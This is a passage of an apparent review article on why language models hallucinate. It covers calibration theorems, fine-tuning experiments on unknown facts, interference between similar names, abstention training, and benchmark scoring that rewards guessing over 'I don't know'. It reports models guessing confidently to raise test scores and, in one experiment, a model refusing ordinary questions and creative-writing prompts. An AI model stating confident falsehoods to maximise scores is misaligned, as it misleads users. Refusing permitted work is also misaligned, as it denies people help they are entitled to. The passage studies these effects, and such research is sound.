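With 10,000 examples the sampling term is 0.90, far larger than s, so the formula gives no useful bound. This is a weakness of the proof, not evidence that small models are more truthful. The constants are the same in the 2025 and *Nature* versions. The 35 comes from rounding up 6 ln 300, or 34.2. Using the tighter expressions from the middle of the proof reduces the sampling term at 10,000 examples to about 0.33, still more than 20%.

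Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the errors. Suppose 30% of the texts that discuss a minor official's birthday say the date is unknown. The calibrated learner then says "I don't know" 30% of the time and guesses a date the other 70% of the time. It copies how often the writers didn't know the date, regardless of whether it has seen the date itself.

A low value of s does not guarantee truthful output, because the theorem gives only a lower limit on the rate of false statements. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, as expected for facts that recur constantly. But they have often made up references to books and articles, even though publications tend to be listed in many places, such as library catalogs, personal websites and other papers' bibliographies. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably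 than a database does.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that if a model has limited memory for telling facts from non-facts, the most efficient use of that memory gives some non-facts the same high confidence as facts. Small transformers trained on random strings showed this pattern. These errors differ from a wrong guess among 365 equally likely dates because the model's probabilities are wrong too.

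### Experiments on rare facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, varied how often facts repeated in the training data to test the effect on hallucination. They trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

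That is half the increase expected if the floor equaled the share of facts seen once. However, the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Like trigram models, bigram models can attach the second half of one film's record to the first half of another's. Miao and Kearns found that models with a longer memory hallucinated less.

They then fine-tuned four small language models from the T5 and GPT-2 families on 10,000 invented biographies. The models again hallucinated less when fewer biographies appeared only once in the data. They also tried deliberately damaging calibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training. In the smallest T5 model, this cut hallucinations by about 40%, as the theorem allows, but accuracy on direct questions stopped improving, while it kept improving without the repetition. In the GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of current chatbots,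 late repetition increased hallucinations, and early repetition cut them by 8% to 10%. The study's two listed reviewers have the same initials and institutions as Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved the first version of the theorem in 2024.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied training that protects personal data by limiting how much a model can learn from any single example. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training data ended, then had it write articles on the same topics. On artificial intelligence topics, an automatic checker found 37.7% of claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with moderate privacy protection and 31.6% with stricter protection. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 32.9%. The drop under moderate protection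 was not statistically significant on these topics, though human raters also found more errors.

Ramesh and colleagues found that models trained with privacy protection learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data. Under strict protection, models did not learn facts even at the highest frequencies tested. The models still wrote about the facts they had not learned, and made false claims.

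These experiments used facts that researchers had selected or invented, mostly in fine-tuning. Testing the link in pre-training would require counting facts across trillions of words. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) takes a step toward this. It counts how often phrases from prompts and answers appear in RedPajama, an open training corpus, and uses the counts to help detect hallucinations. Counting phrases is easier than counting facts because the same fact can be worded in many ways.

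### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that users ask the same questions as the training text contains, in the same proportions. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and expect more errors when it fails, but the theorem gives no figure for the increase. Suppose 20% of birthday mentions in new text concern people the model has never read about. If a user asks only about private individuals who appear nowhere in the training text, a model that always answers would be wrong nearly every time.

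The theorem therefore does not explain failures under distribution shift, such as the robot arms' failures when a camera moved. The 2025 version lists shift as a separate cause of error. It gives the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which some models might get wrong because the question is rare in their training text. False statements in the training data are another cause.

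A model can also be wrong about facts it has seen many times. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes how a model may choose an association that is more common in the pre-training text over the one the prompt supports.

### Is hallucination inevitable?

Several researchers have argued that hallucination is inevitable in any language model. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give two arguments from the theory of computation in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*. For the simpler one, they number all possible models and all possible questions. They then define the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once.

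The other argument uses the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this for every program. If a model always answered yes or no and was wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table with the right answers for those programs would solve the halting problem. A model that always answers must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

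Neither argument shows that a model has to state falsehoods. The first counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and the second requires the model to say yes or no. A model that could abstain would never be wrong if it ran the program for an hour, said "yes" if the program stopped, and otherwise said "I don't know". Infinitely many errors can also be a negligible share of the questions people ask, as Suzuki and colleagues argued in 2025.

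Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a system that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. Their theorem implies that this system can't be calibrated to the text, and they accept in the *Nature* version that models should become poorly calibrated in this sense after further training.

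Poor calibration here means only that the model's output no longer has the same statistics as its training text. The model can still say "I don't know" instead of guessing, and report accurate confidence in the answers it gives. On AA-Omniscience, models that answered similar shares of questions correctly had very different hallucination rates, which supports the view that much hallucination is avoidable.

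### The price of never being wrong

The question-and-answer database avoids errors by covering very little. Theorists have studied this trade-off between errors and coverage in a setting where a program sees only valid examples from an unknown "language" (a set of strings) and has to produce new ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that a program can eventually produce only valid new strings, even when it can never work out which language it is seeing.

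A program that learns an unknown set from valid examples can avoid producing invalid ones by being cautious. Suppose the set is either the even numbers or the multiples of 4, and the examples so far are 4, 12 and 20. A cautious program would continue with 8 and 16, which are valid either way, but it would miss 6 and 10 if the true set is the even numbers. A program that includes 6 and 10 would be wrong if the true set is the multiples of 4. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved in 2025 that for many families of languages (sets of valid strings), a program that goes beyond its examples must either produce invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones.

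Accepting more errors does not always gain more coverage. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) measures coverage as the fraction of the language that a program eventually produces. For any error rate above zero and any coverage up to one half, the paper constructs a family of languages for which a program can achieve both. No program can cover more of those languages, whatever its error rate, or make fewer errors, however little it covers.

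Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that a model can't avoid hallucination just by giving up calibration if it still makes statements that are not in its training data. They assume that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If each unseen statement has a 1 in 365 chance of being true, a model that makes unseen statements 10% of the time will state falsehoods almost 10% of the time, however well calibrated it is. More training data does not help if the model keeps making unseen statements at that rate.

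The assumption of equal likelihood is reasonable for birthdays but not for subjects with rules. Someone who has never seen the sum 3,417 + 286 can still work it out. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) replaces the assumption with a "frontier" of unseen statements that are plausible but not certain given the data. If each has a 50% chance of being true, a model that states them makes, on average, one discovery for every false statement, and if the chance is 90%, it makes nine.

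Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once. On held-out materials from the same database, a higher share led to more correct new formulas but also more wrong ones. A formula counted as correct only if it exactly matched the recorded one, so some of the wrong ones may have been workable alternatives.

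Running the training data through the model three or five times instead of once made calibration worse as the share of once-seen combinations rose. A higher share also no longer led to more discoveries among materials added to the database later.

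## Does fine-tuning on written answers teach a model to make things up?

A base model already states falsehoods before any fine-tuning. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an April 2023 talk at Berkeley that supervised fine-tuning can make this worse even if every example answer is true. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described a language model as containing a kind of network of facts from its pre-training text, and fine-tuning as teaching the model to turn those facts into answers. When an example gives "sci-fi" as the genre of *Star Wars*, a model that has the fact learns to say what it knows. But if an example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the model has never come across *Solo*, it learns to answer without knowing.

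In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) describes two possible outcomes in the second case. The model may memorize that one answer, which does no harm but is of little use, because nobody can write an example for every question. Or it may generalize, which is the purpose of fine-tuning, and learn to produce answers it has no basis for. Goldberg limits the argument to questions the model has to answer from its own knowledge. The problem doesn't arise when the model summarizes a supplied text or writes a story.

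The training loss explains why the habit would spread. Suppose no example answer says "I don't know", but the model gives that reply probability *a*. That leaves only 1 − *a* for real answers, which adds −ln(1 − *a*) to the loss on every question. If *a* is 0.3, the extra loss is 0.36. Training therefore pushes *a* toward zero, even on questions the model can't answer.

People who write example answers can't avoid this by being careful, because they don't know what the model knows. Leo Gao's earlier post, *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021), makes the same point about human demonstrators, who may know more than the model that imitates them. The same mismatch can occur when another model writes the answers. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would pick up its way of answering and hallucinate more. Goldberg adds that such a model may learn to decline questions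 it could have answered, because ChatGPT declined them.

Whether the argument holds depends on which of the two outcomes occurs, which is an empirical question, although Goldberg says that it "provably holds". Readers of his essay raised two objections. One is that fine-tuning that updates every weight might simply store the new fact, as pre-training does. The other is that an OpenAI paper that Schulman co-wrote on InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, reported fewer hallucinations after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model.

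### Training on facts the model lacks

Testing the argument requires finding out which facts a model has already learned. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, short questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, which happened for 36% of the questions. The label seems accurate, since the fine-tuned models in the table below got at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions right.

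Gekhman and colleagues then built fine-tuning sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They trained some models only until accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and others for 50 passes, by which time the models reproduced every training answer. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so the new facts could not help, and a lower score meant that the model had become worse at using knowledge it already had.

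Even with early stopping, models trained on a larger share of unknown facts scored lower, mainly because their training sets contained fewer known facts. Removing the unknown facts barely changed the early-stopping results, because models stopped early had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, the unknown facts clearly lowered scores, in proportion to their share. The table shows models trained on a single kind of fact.

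| Facts in the training set | All test questions, early stop | All test questions, 50 passes | Questions the base model always got right, early stop | Same questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's top answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Top answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Only random samples ever right | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
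| Never right (unknown) | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

A model that had fully learned a set of facts unknown to the base model lost more than 40 points of accuracy on questions that the base model had answered correctly every time. The best training set contained facts that the base model got right only some of the time, apparently because they gave it practice in recalling facts it knew less well.

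A simple formula describes the effect of training on both kinds of fact. Write K for the number of known examples the model has learned and U for the number of unknown ones, each as a share of the training set. Then test accuracy, in percent, is roughly

36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U

Learning an unknown fact therefore hurt the model about as much as learning a known one helped it. Gekhman and colleagues repeated the test on seven types of question that were missing from the training data. Training on unknown places, for example, made the model worse at naming the founders of organizations. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had learned a general behavior of answering without grounds, as Schulman predicted. But the penalty was smaller on these questions, 3.0 instead of 8.3.

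They also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With a training set that was half unknown, the model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose from 43.0% to 61.8% and stayed there after 50 passes, but it answered only 58.7% of the questions. As a share of all test questions, right answers fell from 43% to about 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

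The study used one model and one-phrase answers, with no other tasks mixed in. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely runs for 50 passes, so the early-stopping results are closer to normal practice than the largest effects are.

### The default answer to an unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) propose in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model with no idea of the answer falls back on a "blind guess", the single prediction that would have given the lowest total loss across all the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. In supervised fine-tuning, this guess gives each answer a probability equal to its frequency among those examples.

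Suppose all the unfamiliar examples are multiple-choice questions with four options, and the recorded answer is B half the time and C the other half. A model that can't tell the questions apart has an average loss of ln 4, or 1.39, if it gives each letter a probability of 25%, and ln 2, or 0.69, if it gives B and C 50% each. Training therefore pushes the model to learn this pattern, even though the pattern doesn't depend on the content of any particular question.

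Kang and colleagues built such a dataset from MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and used it to fine-tune Llama 2 7B. They ranked new questions by how poorly the base model answered them when given only a few worked examples. On familiar questions, the fine-tuned model favored the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, its probabilities moved toward 50% each for B and C, even when the right answer was A or D. A second model, whose unfamiliar training examples had answers spread evenly over the four letters, moved toward 25% each.

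A test with trivia questions separated the number of "I don't know" answers in the training data from their placement. The researchers trained three models:

- One model saw the true answer to every question. It gave more and more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- Another saw "I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions only. It abstained more and more as questions became less familiar.
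- The last saw just as many "I don't know" answers, but on questions picked at random. It abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

The experiment supports Schulman's view that the answers attached to unfamiliar examples determine how a model responds to questions it can't answer. It doesn't show that fine-tuning on true answers makes a model guess more than before, because the base model had also answered the unfamiliar questions wrongly, which is how Kang and colleagues identified them.

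A model that guesses blindly on multiple-choice questions can be calibrated across many of them, but a user who sees only one letter can't tell that it is a guess.

The same default appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning, where the reward for abstaining determined whether the model guessed. It also appeared in reward models, which score answers during that training. A reward model whose unfamiliar examples were all correct answers gave high scores to unfamiliar answers, whether true or false. Reinforcement learning with such a reward model would encourage false statements about obscure subjects.

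As a remedy, Kang and colleagues trained the reward model on answers that Llama 2 itself had written, labeled by an automatic fact-checker. Llama 2's answers on unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to give low scores to unfamiliar claims. After training with this reward model, 64% of Llama 2's statements in biographies were true, compared with 53% when the reward model had trained on GPT-3.5's answers and 47% after supervised fine-tuning alone. In plot summaries of books and films, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.

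### Forgetting what the model knew

A different explanation is that learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) had already hinted at this. It found that when a fully fine-tuned model made a mistake, the wrong words had often come from a training example on a similar subject. The effect was weaker with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to the weights instead of changing all of them.

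In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open-weight model, on 8,000 questions it could reliably answer and 8,000 it couldn't. They then tested it on other questions that it could reliably answer before training. In the first pass or two through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the test questions peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model began to absorb the new facts. When the researchers left out the new facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

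They found two ways to limit the damage. One was to freeze part of the network so that training couldn't change it. A language model alternates between attention layers, which pass information between words, and feed-forward layers, which earlier research links to storing facts.

| What training could change | New facts learned | Known test questions still right |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 94.6% | 78.0% |
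| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All weights, with self-distillation | Over 93% | 91% |
| All weights, no new facts in the data | Not applicable | 95.8% |

With the feed-forward layers frozen, the model learned the format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all the old ones. Freezing these layers suits a developer who wants to change how a model answers without changing what it knows. Freezing other parts gave the same pattern, with the model forgetting fewer old facts when it learned fewer new ones.

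Self-distillation lets the model learn the new facts too. The researchers first trained the model for one pass on known facts only and saved a copy as the "teacher". They then trained on the full mixture with a loss that combined the usual loss on the recorded answer and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the current model's. The divergence term penalizes the model for drifting from its earlier predictions.

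A model can learn a new fact even while it is penalized for departing from its old predictions. In a simplified version, with both parts of the loss weighted equally and no further adjustments, the combined loss is lowest when the model averages the recorded answer and the teacher's probabilities. Suppose the recorded answer is Greece, and the teacher gave Greece 2%, Italy 60% and other countries 38%. The average gives Greece 51%, Italy 30% and the others 19%. Greece is now the top answer, so the model has learned the fact. Ordinary training would keep raising Greece toward 100%, and each further step changes weights that other facts depend on.

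With self-distillation, accuracy on the known questions fell by only about 2 points from its peak. Low-rank adaptation and penalizing changes to the weights worked much less well, leaving accuracy between 78% and 84%. Two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, lost 11 to 12 points rather than 15, and self-distillation again removed most of the drop. Accuracy fell further, by 18 to 19 points, on facts that these models had got right only some of the time.

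The effects were smaller on ordinary instruction data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers in which facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary fine-tuning, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 when only the attention layers were trained. Accuracy had risen early in training, so ordinary fine-tuning left the model only 2.6 points below where it started. Self-distillation did not reduce the quality of the answers, as judged by another model, while training only the attention layers reduced it slightly.

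### Why similar names interfere

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for the forgetting. A model might run out of capacity to store facts, it might learn the habit Schulman described of answering whether or not it knows, or new facts might interfere with old ones that the network represents in a similar way. To tell these apart, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

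The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. With a million new facts, the name-like places caused a 39-point drop in accuracy on facts the model had known, while the identifiers caused a drop of at most 4 points at any scale. If the model were running out of room to store facts, we would expect similar losses for both, since the number of facts was the same. We would also expect similar losses if the model were learning a habit of answering without knowledge, because all the facts were equally new to it.

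The researchers then made partly random names, using 10,000 facts of each kind. They measured how similar the base model's internal representation of each kind of name was to its representations of real cities, on a scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities before training | Drop on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
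| Mostly random | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Partly random | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Their explanation treats the network as an associative memory. Each place has a key, which is the network's internal representation of its name, and the memory links each key to a country. Looking up Milan means comparing its key with everything in the memory and choosing the country with the highest score. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises the score of Greece for Bergadena, but it also raises it for any place with a similar key:

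change in Milan's score for Greece = (size of the update) × (overlap between the two keys)

If the update raises Bergadena's score for Greece by 1, Milan's score for Greece rises by 0.7 when the overlap between them is 0.7, and by 0.1 when it is 0.1. The model gets Milan's country wrong when another country's score overtakes Italy's, so facts with a narrow lead are the easiest to lose. This fits the larger losses on facts that the models had recalled less reliably.

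A large set of new facts pushes Milan toward many countries, and much of this cancels out. What remains grows as

overlap × √(number of new facts)

so four times as many new facts double the disturbance, and so does twice the overlap. This formula is only a rough guide. If the similarities in the table were the overlaps, a million identifiers would disturb old facts as much as about 400,000 name-like places. In the experiment, the million identifiers did less damage than 10,000 name-like places. Kaplan and colleagues accept that their theory predicts only the order of the conditions, not the size of the effect.

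They also measured how far the network's internal representations of known places moved during training. Learning the format moved them by about 5% under every method. The movement then grew to about 11% with name-like places but stayed near 5% with identifiers or self-distillation.

### Does interference rule out Schulman's account?

The evidence for interference is strong on the questions Kaplan and colleagues tested, but they define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Schulman's claim is about questions the model could never answer. If a model had learned from a million identifiers to name a country for any unfamiliar place, their test would not detect it, because every question in the test is about a place the model knows.

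The identifiers may also be a poor way to teach a model to guess, because it could learn to do so only when a name looks like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The effect on real place names would then be small even if Schulman's account is correct, so a small drop is only weak evidence against it.

In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the fine-tuning examples determined whether the model guessed or abstained on questions that the base model couldn't answer. Interference doesn't explain this, because the model had no correct answer to lose. Gekhman and colleagues' results are harder to attribute to one cause. They tested known and unknown facts together, and the large losses on facts the base model always got right look like forgetting. The penalty was smaller on types of question missing from the training data. Interference could explain this, since it should weaken as subjects become less alike, but so could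 a learned habit of guessing that carries over only partly.

Both mechanisms may therefore operate in the same training run, one turning right answers into wrong ones and the other turning possible abstentions into guesses. They need different remedies. Self-distillation protects the model's existing knowledge, but its teacher is a copy of the same model, trained on data with no abstentions, so there is no reason to expect the model to learn from it when to abstain.

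### Limiting answers to what the model knows

If models learn to make things up from example answers that go beyond their knowledge, developers could remove the parts the model doesn't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways of doing this with Qwen 3 4B and 3,468 prompts with answers written by volunteers.

Their most elaborate method, Recall Rewrite, has another model split each answer into claims and write five questions about each one. The base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradictory one. The other model then rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known.

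The researchers asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages and used an automatic checker to compare every claim with the person's page.

| Answers used in fine-tuning | Claims that the page supported | Number of supported claims | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
| The base model's own answers, unfiltered | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
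| The base model's own answers, keeping only claims that Wikipedia supported | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Original answers, minus claims to which the base model gave low probability | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Original answers, minus claims it couldn't recall (Recall Rewrite) | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Training on the model's own unfiltered answers does not solve the problem. Those answers are unlikely to contain facts the model lacks, but they can contain falsehoods, which the model was already producing before fine-tuning. Training on them reinforces the same guesses.

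Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 36% to 56%, but the model refused to write biographies of half the people, and the number of supported claims also halved. Unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Most refusals were for people the ordinary model had made things up about. The remaining biographies still had about ten supported claims each, but they covered the people the model knew more about, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

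Becker and colleagues also tested Schulman's claim more directly than by comparing methods. They built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only the share of factual claims in the answers that were known to the model. When all the claims were known, the trained model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, and the pages supported 51.8% of its claims. When half were unknown, it refused 13, and the pages supported 39.5% of its claims. When all were unknown, it refused 4, and the pages supported 39.1%.

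The three models had seen equal numbers of refusals, so the difference came from the other answers in their training sets. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' trivia experiment. A model can learn to abstain on unfamiliar subjects only if its training examples abstain on them, and a training set that answers half of the unfamiliar questions teaches it to answer them. The sets also differed in one other way, which is that the answers with only unknown claims were shorter.

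The model also refused questions it should have answered. One of the researchers' benchmarks mixes ordinary questions with an equal number about things that don't exist. With Recall Rewrite, the model declined 79% of the questions about nonexistent things, up from 51%. Based on the published precision figures, it also declined about 47% of the ordinary questions, up from about 24%. In an instruction-following test, it refused 30 of 541 prompts. Most of those 30 were requests for creative writing, which need little factual knowledge.

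The results were similar but weaker for OLMo 3 7B, another open model. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 37.3% to 47.3%, with 120 refusals, but cut the number of supported claims from 5,347 to 3,730. The released version of OLMo 3, after preference tuning and reinforcement learning on much more data, had a higher share of supported claims than Recall Rewrite (51.8%) and more of them (4,860), although it refused 229 times. Becker and colleagues did not test whether limiting the example answers would still help a model that goes through those later stages.

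## Do tests and reinforcement learning reward guessing?

After supervised fine-tuning, developers usually train a model further with preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and choose between versions partly by benchmark scores. Whether these steps encourage guessing depends largely on how the scoring treats "I don't know".

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, so a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a chance *q* of being right, giving it earns *q* points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever *q* is above zero.

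Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Some answer must be right, and there are finitely many plausible ones, so the model must give at least one a positive probability. The proof assumes that "I don't know" is never the right answer, and some tests deliberately break that assumption. In one question from a benchmark on social bias, a Christian and a Muslim run from a bombing, and the model must say who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell.

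In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in an exam. They imagine two models that know the same things, but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses. If each knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and a guess on the rest is right one time in ten, the model that abstains scores 60, while the one that guesses scores 64 but also gives 36 false answers.

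Something close to this happened with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to make its best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to make its best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

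In the ordinary test, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the question told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate. It answered about 62 more questions in every hundred than in the ordinary test but got only about 6 more right, so most of its abstentions had been on questions where a guess would have been wrong.

### How large should the penalty be?

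Subtracting points for errors changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then answering earns on average

q − (1 − q) L

This is positive only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). Call that threshold t. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen threshold, the penalty has to be

L = t / (1 − t)

| Answer only if more than this sure (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (L) |
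|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

With a penalty of 3, an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 75% as 2.) Giving credit of t for an abstention and nothing for an error creates the same incentive, and Kalai and colleagues find that form easier to explain in a prompt.

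A single threshold tests confidence only coarsely, because a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure should both answer when the threshold is 75%. Testing at many thresholds is more informative. Suppose a model with confidence p answers whenever p is above the threshold, and g is 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With partial credit for abstaining, its average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is

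(1 + g)/2 − (p − g)²/2

The last term is half the Brier score. Averaging the penalties over thresholds therefore gives a proper scoring rule, and a model does best by acting on its true chance of being right.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up elevator weight limit, and that overstating the limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student study.

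### What the main benchmarks count

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues looked at ten evaluations featured on four well-known leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine included multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics, SWE-bench (2,294 programming problems from real projects) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions in dozens of fields).

The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly false answer.

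Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, which was above 70% for most models. This does not measure hallucination, because a model that answers every question wrong but always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error.

Guessing also matters less in some kinds of tests. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues that models should never make up facts but that an attempt at a programming task can be useful even if it might fail. A programmer can run the code and discard it if it doesn't work, while a reader who asks for a date usually can't check the answer as easily.

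The survey shows that an incentive exists, but not that it has an effect. It doesn't document a company rejecting a more honest model for scoring lower, and companies do sometimes accept lower scores. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though its tendency to abstain lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA.

### Stating the penalty in the question

If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, a model lacks the information to distinguish an exam that rewards guesses from a user who would prefer no answer to a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rule in the question. For a penalty of 1, the question might include a note that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if its answer is less than 50% likely to be right.

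A February 2026 test of the idea on SimpleQA used Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question first on its own and then with a simple check against hallucination, in which it wrote two independent answers and judged whether they agreed. If they agreed, the first answer stood. Otherwise, the reply became "I don't know".

In each cell below, the first number is the model's average score alone and the second is its score with the check.

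| Model | No penalty, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, unstated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

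The unstated scores also give the share of wrong answers, because the score with a penalty of 1 is the share right minus the share wrong. For Grok 4, the check cut wrong answers from 47% to 15% of questions. It also cut right answers from 49% to 36%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the check.

The check helped in every column except that one. When the question stated a rubric with no penalty for errors, however, abstaining could never help, so the researchers had to use a different check that picked the better of two answers. The gains of 1 or 2 points there come from having a second try. With a penalty of 1, the check helped even when the question didn't mention the penalty, so subtracting points for errors is enough to favor the check. Stating the rubric also gives the model a chance to adjust. Without the check, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question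 stated the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the question stated the rule. They would have scored higher by saying "I don't know" every time. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means the model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it chose to answer. A calibrated model that answered only when it was more than 75% sure would have been right on more than 75% of them.

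In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but the increase was too small. A model could give too many wrong answers because it overestimates its chances of being right, or because it estimates them fairly well but follows the instruction badly. Only the first kind of model is miscalibrated, and the result doesn't show which kind these are.

The experiment used default settings and didn't equalize cost, so it isn't a ranking of the four models. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be. A model could therefore learn to follow stated rubrics in tests and go on guessing in ordinary conversation.

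### Right-or-wrong rewards in training

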